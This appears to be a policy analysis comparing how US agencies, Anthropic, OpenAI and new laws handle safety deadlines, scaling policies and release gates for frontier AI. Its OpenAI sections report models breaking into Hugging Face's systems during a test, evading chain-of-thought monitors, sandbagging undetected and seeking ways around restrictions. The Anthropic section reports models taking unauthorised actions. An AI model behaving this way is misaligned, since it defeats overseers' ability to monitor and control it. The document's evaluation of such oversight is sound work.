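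A downgrade just before a deadline is weaker evidence of evasion, because deadlines also prompt agencies to check their labels. The evidence would be stronger if agencies mostly downgraded systems whose safeguards were unfinished. An office with no stake in the systems could also reclassify a sample of the downgraded ones without knowing which safeguards were complete. If it agreed with most of the downgrades, critics would have much less reason to worry.

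The lack of extensions may have encouraged relabelling. Veterans Affairs uses a program called REACH VET to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. If such a program were missing only its public feedback process on 3 April, switching it off for a month would be a poor way to protect veterans. A 30-day deferral with a named owner would be better, but the memorandum allows only a waiver, a new label or a shutdown. The argument for deferral is much weaker for Mobile Fortify, which in January still lacked an impact assessment, a fail-safe and an appeals process.

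### Who checks the agencies

Each agency decides which of its uses are high-impact and whether it has met the practices. Even the independent reviewer works for the agency. OMB can ask for an agency's records, but the memorandum sets no penalty for keeping a non-compliant system running. It also creates no rights for the public, so a traveller misidentified by an app cannot rely on the memorandum in court.

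Outside reviewers have continued to find problems since the deadline. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, and it published no inventory until spring 2026, according to congressional auditors cited by FedScoop, although the law had required one since 2022. In September its inspector general said that it needed better classifications for high-impact uses, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (FedScoop, 2026). The same month, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) described a report that found hundreds of AI uses at the tax agency, some without a risk assessment. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that Homeland Security and ICE had failed to meet even minimal standards of transparency.

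OMB could make evasion easier to detect with a small change to its AI inventory form, which could keep a system's old label, deployment status and safeguard answers next to the new ones, with the reason for each change. Its remediation plans for computer security have shown the original deadline beside any new one since 2001. With this change, Customs and Border Protection could still have downgraded its traveller app, but its earlier answers would have remained visible.

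## Anthropic: from a promise to pause to a public list of dated goals

Unlike the federal agencies, which had to follow a rule written by the White House, Anthropic writes its own. From 2023 its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to stop work on a dangerous model if the matching safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up that commitment and began publishing a list of safety goals with target dates. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with California's AI law.

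### How the original policy worked

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version of the original design, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a biological weapon. It tested its models regularly. If a model reached a threshold, the company had to meet a stricter security standard to prevent theft of the weights, a stricter deployment standard to prevent misuse, or both. Anthropic called its most important set of safeguards in these years AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). If these safeguards were not ready, the company could go ahead only with a substitute that gave the same level of assurance.

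The gate seems to have worked at least once. Anthropic had the ASL-3 protections in place when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with getting many departments to work together on the protections, though the company is judging its own policy.

### Lapses in testing and a narrower security standard

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it fell short during the first year, which it disclosed in October 2024:

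- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy.
- Some tests left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step.
- In one field, the tests were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required, which allowed for a sixfold increase in scale.

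The late tests were a trivial breach, since three days is about 3% of the interval and some nuclear operators are allowed to extend their test intervals by 25%. The third lapse is more worrying, because a test that understates a model's ability can leave a dangerous model below the threshold, where the policy requires no extra safeguards. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

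For three of the four lapses, Anthropic's remedy included changing the rule. It extended the interval to six months, clarified the wording on autonomy tests, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic had a reasonable case for this. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month interval had forced teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. Still, an organisation that can loosen a rule after breaking it is under less pressure to comply the next time.

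Anthropic made two later changes shortly before the stricter safeguards first applied. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below. It explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. The summary on its updates page mentioned only the replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published when Claude Opus 4 came out, argued that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

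The other change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. The ASL-3 security standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee who tried to steal the weights.

Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was many people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the model's safeguards generally, was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This is plausible, but an employee who stole the weights could also publish them, giving many people access to an unguarded model. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have met the standard as previously worded. If not, the footnote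 was effectively a waiver.

### What version 3 kept

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its protections. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two compare as follows in version 3.4, which has been in force since July.

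| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or stronger ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous, whether by using the model or by stealing it |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to make new weapons of this kind | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security that can resist many state hackers |
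| Being able to sabotage important work | Describe the model's behaviour, the monitoring and the risk in regular reports | A strong argument that the model will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research | Complete several security, logging and testing projects, and publish reports with outside review | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious staff up to the chief executive, and the model's own goals |

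Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations in the first and third rows but does not guarantee it. It says it cannot commit to following the other two unilaterally. The gap between its plans and its recommendations is largest in the second row, where it would respond to a much more dangerous ability by applying its current level of protection more widely, while recommending a higher level to everyone.

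The commitment to delay still applies in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the last threshold. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, in which case Anthropic must match their overall reduction in risk. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to skip safeguards would probably be greatest.

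A lot therefore depends on how Anthropic defines automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause of much of the change. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year would bring two years of progress, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

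In July Anthropic specified that AI tools do not cross the threshold if they merely keep progress from slowing, even if it would be far slower without them. It argued that the trend would then probably continue at the same pace, and the threshold is meant to detect acceleration. The distinction makes sense for forecasting, but it means that AI could take over a large share of the company's research without triggering either of the remaining commitments to delay.

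### Risk reports and outside review

Version 3 added Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each one assesses the danger from the company's models, including some that only its own staff use, and explains why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also cover any safety goals the company missed. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report. If their case rests largely on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve it too.

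Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their conclusions. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

The reviewers have 30 days to comment and may receive the report up to a week after the board does, so their comments could arrive after the company has decided to go ahead. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. It also has 30 days to publish an analysis when it finds that a model already in internal use poses significantly more risk than those it has analysed publicly, but it does not have to stop using the model in the meantime.

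### The Roadmap compared with a remediation plan

Most of Anthropic's planned improvements now appear in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments". The entries have some features of a remediation plan but lack others.

| Part of a remediation plan | The public Roadmap |
|---|---|
| Gap | Describes a desired improvement, usually without naming a requirement that Anthropic fails to meet |
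| Owner | Gives an area, such as security, but no person |
| Milestones | Few, though one security project had a first phase and a date for deciding what came next |
| Deadline | A target date for each goal, which Anthropic can change |
| Interim measure | None for individual goals, though Anthropic separately promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections |
| Closeout | Anthropic judges its own results and publishes a summary |
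| Consequence | A missed goal does not stop any model, but the company must discuss it in a Risk Report |

A defence contractor's plan starts from a control it has failed to meet, so an assessor can later check whether the contractor meets it. The most important difference is that Anthropic's goals have no such starting point. Anthropic hopes to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, and a goal like that is much harder for an outsider to check. The company redacts some details to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full version to its employees, board and trust.

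The Roadmap does have a good public record of changes. Anthropic keeps the old wording and target date of every goal it has completed or significantly changed, much as Daniels required of federal agencies in 2001. In July it even logged correcting a typo that had put one deadline 15 days too early. Anthropic also says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company cannot achieve it. This commitment is not binding, but critics can judge the company against it.

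### How Anthropic did on its first goals

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) covers five former goals. Separating the individual projects gives seven pieces of work with their own dates.

| Work | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report on keeping customers' data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose and start long-term security projects | 1 April 2026 | Recorded as done on 2 April |
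| List what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Develop policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as done on 8 July |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Done by the target date |
| Systematic checks of Claude's training and behaviour | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly done |
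| Automated red-teaming that matches human testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic finished two items early and one on time. It recorded two others as complete one day and seven days after their target dates, though it may have finished them sooner. It postponed one by four and a half months and dropped one. This is a fairly good record for voluntary goals, but four of the seven items called for a document, an inventory or a choice of projects. Some of the hardest work is not due yet, including hardening the company's systems and centrally recording all its important AI development.

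The red-teaming goal was the clearest success, partly because Anthropic had set a test in advance. Its automated system had to find ways around the model's safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. The company compared the two on 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed a day or two, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison used only biological weapons filters.

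The secure research environment shows why some flexibility is useful. Ten days before the first deadline, Anthropic postponed the work to September so that the same people could instead strengthen the systems it already used. That was probably the safer choice, since an inventory for a future environment does not stop anyone from stealing weights today. By October the team had gone beyond an inventory and built prototypes to measure how much extreme security would slow staff down, but it had done little work on the matching physical security.

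The goal on Claude's training and behaviour is harder to judge. Anthropic had promised to check a representative sample of its training data against the published principles for how Claude should behave. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It also tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it had intended. It retired the goal 18 days after the deadline, and the Roadmap now has no alignment goal.

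A check that finds no violations may be unnecessary, or it may be failing to detect them. Anthropic could have planted known violations in the sample to see whether the process caught them, but its update does not mention such a test. If the process had caught nearly all of them, there would be little reason to object to ending it.

The same goal had explicitly allowed a deferral. Anthropic planned to complete an alignment audit of any significantly more capable model before releasing it to the public. For internal use, the officer responsible for the policy could, and "usually will", allow temporary deployment before the audit was finished. The staff then had to complete it within "a reasonable period". Like FirstEnergy at Davis-Besse, the company would be deferring an inspection, but without setting a date for it.

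### The dispute over dropping the commitment

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because its rivals would keep going. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

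Whether this is right depends largely on how much Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other companies safer, and how much it speeds them up. Chief executive Amodei argues that rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices when they see those practices attracting recruits, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Another weakness is that every developer can make the same argument. If each one goes ahead because the others might, nobody pauses, even if all of them would prefer to.

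Anthropic also argues that fixed lists of controls for future models are too rigid. Its testing lapses in 2024 give this some support, since its own testing methods could not satisfy the rules it had written. But Anthropic could have addressed the rigidity without removing the gate, by requiring itself to make a strong argument for safety before each release and leaving the choice of controls open. It recommends roughly this to the industry.

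Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks the new policy contains "no commitments, only statements of intent". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he concedes that admitting this is better than pretending the old experiment still works. But he thinks the earlier commitments, though never fully binding, did a lot of good because Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter. He also objects that the company promises to make good arguments and then decides for itself which arguments are good.

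Mowshowitz overstates the case a little, because Anthropic still commits to publishing reports, maintaining its current protections and protecting staff who raise concerns. But he is mostly right about whether Anthropic may release a more dangerous model. GovAI's initial reaction was also "rather negative", although GovAI notes in its analysis that Anthropic now promises to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, but does not promise to hold back a model while it catches up.

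### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic has nevertheless paused some of its work several times since giving up its commitment to pause. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this was right. It did so over the summer, after its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped some tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some riskier kinds of training. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

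The pause on general releases and the six-week delay followed in November. The pause lasts until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and the delay applies to the training of its next model. Amodei also described two other steps:

- Anthropic limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

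Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that no incident prompted the training delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. These moves make the delay more credible, because six extra weeks are of little use without people to do the work.

The pause on releases is the closest to a hard gate because it lasts until the classifiers are good enough. The 14-day wait gives testers time to find a problem before the model starts helping to build its successor, but it ends on schedule and does not require them to finish any particular test.

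Critics have mostly objected that the steps are too small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how far the steps would push back dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a median estimate of two to three days' delay from the six-week pause in training, but thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

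The delays are short because research continues during the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one. The paper estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. It uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its result is not independent support for that project's estimates.

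Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, does a simpler calculation. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a loss of control, six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, assuming nothing advances during them. Häggström thinks Anthropic should abandon the project. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, and would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

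These estimates are a fair test of the 14-day wait, which Amodei proposed as a way to slow development, but a weaker test of the training delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have served its purpose even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that investors do not always punish a company for holding back a model, which would weaken the argument that competition makes pausing impossible, but one morning's trading is limited evidence. Nolan also reports unconfirmed rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may have affected the price.

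### Who can check a voluntary pause

A company with discretion can respond to dangers that its rules did not anticipate. No capability threshold would have required Anthropic to stop testing when an outside evaluator accidentally gave a model internet access. Anthropic has been more willing to use its discretion than the NRC was in the years before Davis-Besse. But the company can end a pause as freely as it started one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes does not.

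Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to its models. They come from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still decide whether to go ahead, so the evaluators can report a problem but cannot stop a release.

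The evaluators could still make the current pause much easier to trust. Amodei describes the standard for the misuse classifiers as what Anthropic believes more capable models require. If the company wrote that standard down as a score, such as the share of staged attacks the classifiers must catch, they could run the test and publish the result before general releases resume.

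## OpenAI: safeguards required at High and Critical capability

OpenAI has kept the kind of commitment that Anthropic gave up. It promises not to release a model with certain dangerous abilities until safeguards reduce the risk enough, and it requires safeguards during development as well for the most dangerous models. OpenAI wrote these rules, interprets them, and judges its own compliance. The releases of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 tested this arrangement.

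The rules are in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026 but released Astra under the existing thresholds.

### The two thresholds

The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI chose areas where a model could plausibly cause severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability must be measurable, and the harm must be one that people could not cause with older tools. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. This last criterion is a reason not to defer safeguards, since a safeguard that arrives 90 days late cannot undo such a harm.

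A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | What OpenAI requires at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Strong security, and misuse safeguards before public release | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help |
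| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack, without human guidance |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Strong security | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

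Misalignment here means that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or escaping its test environment.

At Critical capability, OpenAI promises in all three areas to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This would be a weak requirement by itself, because a company can specify a safeguard without building it. But OpenAI also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while it develops a Critical model. The 2025 framework gives pages of examples for High but no standard for Critical. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

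The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimize." The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that OpenAI hardly ever states how sure it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI chooses a test and a pass mark for each safeguard separately for each deployment, so outsiders cannot know in advance what result would stop a release.

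### Who decides, and what a competitor can change

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and safeguards, then recommends whether to go ahead. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI chooses whether to ask outside experts to test a model or its safeguards.

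It is unclear how many specialists still support this process. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

The framework also has a competitor clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

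- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that if criminals can already get an unguarded model, strict limits on OpenAI's model mostly inconvenience honest customers. This is sometimes right, but a second poorly guarded model can still add to the danger if it is better at some attacks, or if the other company later withdraws the first. The requirement to be more protective than the competitor is easy to meet, because almost any safeguard is better than none. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

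Public acknowledgement would at least let critics challenge the decision. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's careless release could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing a change. OpenAI did not cite the clause in its announcements about Astra.

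### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed wording

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. In the system card, a safety report published at release, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold and was applying the safeguards as a precaution. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards included automated monitoring and a program that limited advanced abilities to trusted users.

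Those measures dealt with misuse by customers. Five days after the release, a second article in Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put its separate safeguards against misalignment in place before deployment. If so, OpenAI may also have broken California's SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its own framework.

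OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it needed the extra safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

In the risk column of the framework's table of thresholds, OpenAI uses the phrase "in conjunction with" when explaining that an autonomous model able to bypass its controls could undermine every other protection. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a High model and does not mention autonomy.

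The Midas Project's reading fits the document better than OpenAI's. An appendix to the framework lists several ways to show that misalignment is under control, and one is to show through tests that the model lacks autonomous ability. Cybersecurity is the only area in which a High rating triggers the safeguards, so that option would have little purpose if the requirement never applied to models without autonomy. OpenAI's reading does have some logic, because the safeguards address the risk in the neighbouring column, and a model that cannot work alone for long poses much less of that risk.

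On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI must show before large-scale internal use that the model lacks autonomy or that other protections are good enough. OpenAI believes it can go ahead unless it concludes that the model is autonomous. The nuclear rule on overdue tests puts the burden of proof on the operator by treating untested equipment as broken.

OpenAI might well have met the stricter version. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside test of the model's hacking ability. It scored 86% on short network security tasks but could not keep its reasoning coherent over several stages. This suggests limited autonomy, though OpenAI treats any one test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

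The Midas Project's case is also incomplete, because the disputed requirement applies to large-scale internal use, not public release, and OpenAI does not define "large-scale". To establish a breach, an outsider would need to know how many employees were using the model and for what.

Whichever reading is right, OpenAI explained its narrower one too late. The public learned of it from the safety report that accompanied the model, when the company was already relying on it.

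### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI faced the danger described in the risk column when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model responsible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

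In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. It had not applied those safeguards to its own experiment, so a requirement that applied only at public release would not have stopped the breach.

### Astra's rating and its safeguards

Astra was a different model, still in development. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating by 1 September, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

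| Safeguard | On 7 August | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of Astra when it uses tools, such as running code | In place, according to OpenAI | Still required at release |
| Isolated test environments, network limits and encryption of the weights | Under way, with non-compliant work paused | Many tasks still paused on 18 August; the largest training run restarted on 28 August |
| Alignment tests that can block internal use | Not mentioned | In place by 3 September |
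| Protection against misuse by customers | More testing under way | Judged sufficient on 1 September |
| Monitoring for misaligned behaviour in customers' use | Not yet needed | In place at release |

The tests behind the rating were fairly convincing. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It also found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

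In August, OpenAI paused the Astra activities that failed its new security requirements and let others continue. Whether this complied with the framework again depends on the wording, which commits OpenAI to halt development until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several weeks of defining the new requirements after the July breach, so some Astra work may have gone ahead before they were complete.

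There are good arguments for a partial halt. On 7 August the rating was only a possibility, and a total halt would have stopped the tests needed to determine it. OpenAI also needed to run the model to find out whether its safeguards worked, and it prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to the more secure environments.

After the breach, the company paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until late August. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the regulator let the reactor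 keep running while it had no proof of a leak.

But OpenAI introduced the strictest controls only after its tests had revealed the danger. Before 7 August, it did not require monitoring for every use of Astra with tools. Under the framework, a model should also get extra safeguards during development if OpenAI only forecasts that it will become Critical. An earlier forecast could therefore have led to earlier controls, but OpenAI had just underestimated one model and might not have made that forecast in time.

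### The evidence that the safeguards were enough

OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September, while it was still collecting evidence from a new round of red-teaming. Two days later, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that new automated rounds had taken place. The results may not have changed anything.

In tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters check the requests that get through, and OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. These protections are substantial, but the framework sets no minimum refusal rate, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a rate of 85% would have delayed the release.

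OpenAI also tested whether Astra would cheat. It gave the model extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in more than half of the trials, and Astra never did. Astra did worse in a test with everyday obstacles, such as denied access to a file. It looked for a way around them in 19% of trials, compared with 64% for its predecessor.

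OpenAI also disclosed in the system card that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and Astra has more control over what appears there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes did so during sabotage tasks. It could also deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

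If OpenAI finds that a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the framework requires a safety argument that holds up despite that ability. OpenAI mainly responds that Astra is better aligned and so less likely to try. The tests support this, but OpenAI cautions that a model that passes them all may still ignore restrictions elsewhere. The argument for release therefore depends more on Astra's good behaviour than it would if the monitors were reliable.

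In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, provided an outside check on the rating. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI asked both models to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and both succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version that OpenAI also rates Critical, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

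This supports the Critical rating. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result shows what a thief could do with Astra's weights, but not whether the safeguards were good enough for release. Securing the weights is therefore at least as important as filtering the public product.

### When a company interprets its own gate

OpenAI read its framework narrowly in February, then delayed important work because of it in August. One likely reason is that the breach had made the danger much harder to dismiss. The wording may also have mattered, because the Critical threshold describes fairly concretely what a model can do. Once Astra had found and exploited unknown flaws in well-protected systems, OpenAI had little room to argue. The safeguards disputed in February depended on an undefined scale of internal use and an autonomy condition that OpenAI placed in a different column.

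A company that interprets its own rules can act quickly. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after forming it, without having to prove anything to a regulator. This is a good reason to let a company tighten its rules on weak evidence, but not to let it loosen them by interpretation. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a developer could adopt a similar rule: the stricter reading applies unless the company publishes an amendment, with reasons, before the release. In February this would have required OpenAI to document GPT-5.3-Codex's lack of autonomy. Irregular's results suggest it could probably have done so.

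OpenAI designates a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under California's law. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI may therefore be the only one that can enforce its promise to halt development at Critical capability.

OpenAI has since argued for stronger safety checks across the industry. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards on 30 November. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would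 have to show at each new threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further.

Shared standards would reduce the need for a competitor clause, because careful companies would no longer have to choose between their safeguards and their place in the market. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, where Astra did worse than its predecessor. But OpenAI has not proposed an exact threshold or said how a developer would pass, so it is impossible to tell whether Astra would have met the standard.

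## Laws on frontier AI: what must come before release and what may follow

The European Union and three American states now have laws on frontier AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic cannot rewrite as they can their own safety frameworks. The White House has added an executive order and a voluntary accord. Most of these measures require a developer to publish or report something by a certain date. Only the European rules call for a judgment before release that a model is safe enough, and the developer makes that judgment itself.

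### The European decision before release

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The articles imposing these duties mostly do not tie them to the release date, though an explanatory recital calls for testing before a model first goes on sale.

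The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains most of the timing requirements. It is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act, but the Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed it.

Signatories promise not to develop, sell or use a model unless they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, signatories must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding, and withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary. They cannot proceed on a plan to finish the safeguards later.

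The developer decides what counts as acceptable. For most risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier needs. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's ability or somebody gets around the safeguards. If a developer's framework requires monitoring to catch 95% of staged attacks, it could not release a model with monitoring that catches 70%. But the Code does not stop the developer from setting a lower figure in its framework, provided it can justify the figure to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

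The requirements are also better defined for release than for development. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before a model goes on sale. During development they can rely on lighter tests at trigger points they choose themselves, although their promise to proceed only if the risk is acceptable also covers development and use.

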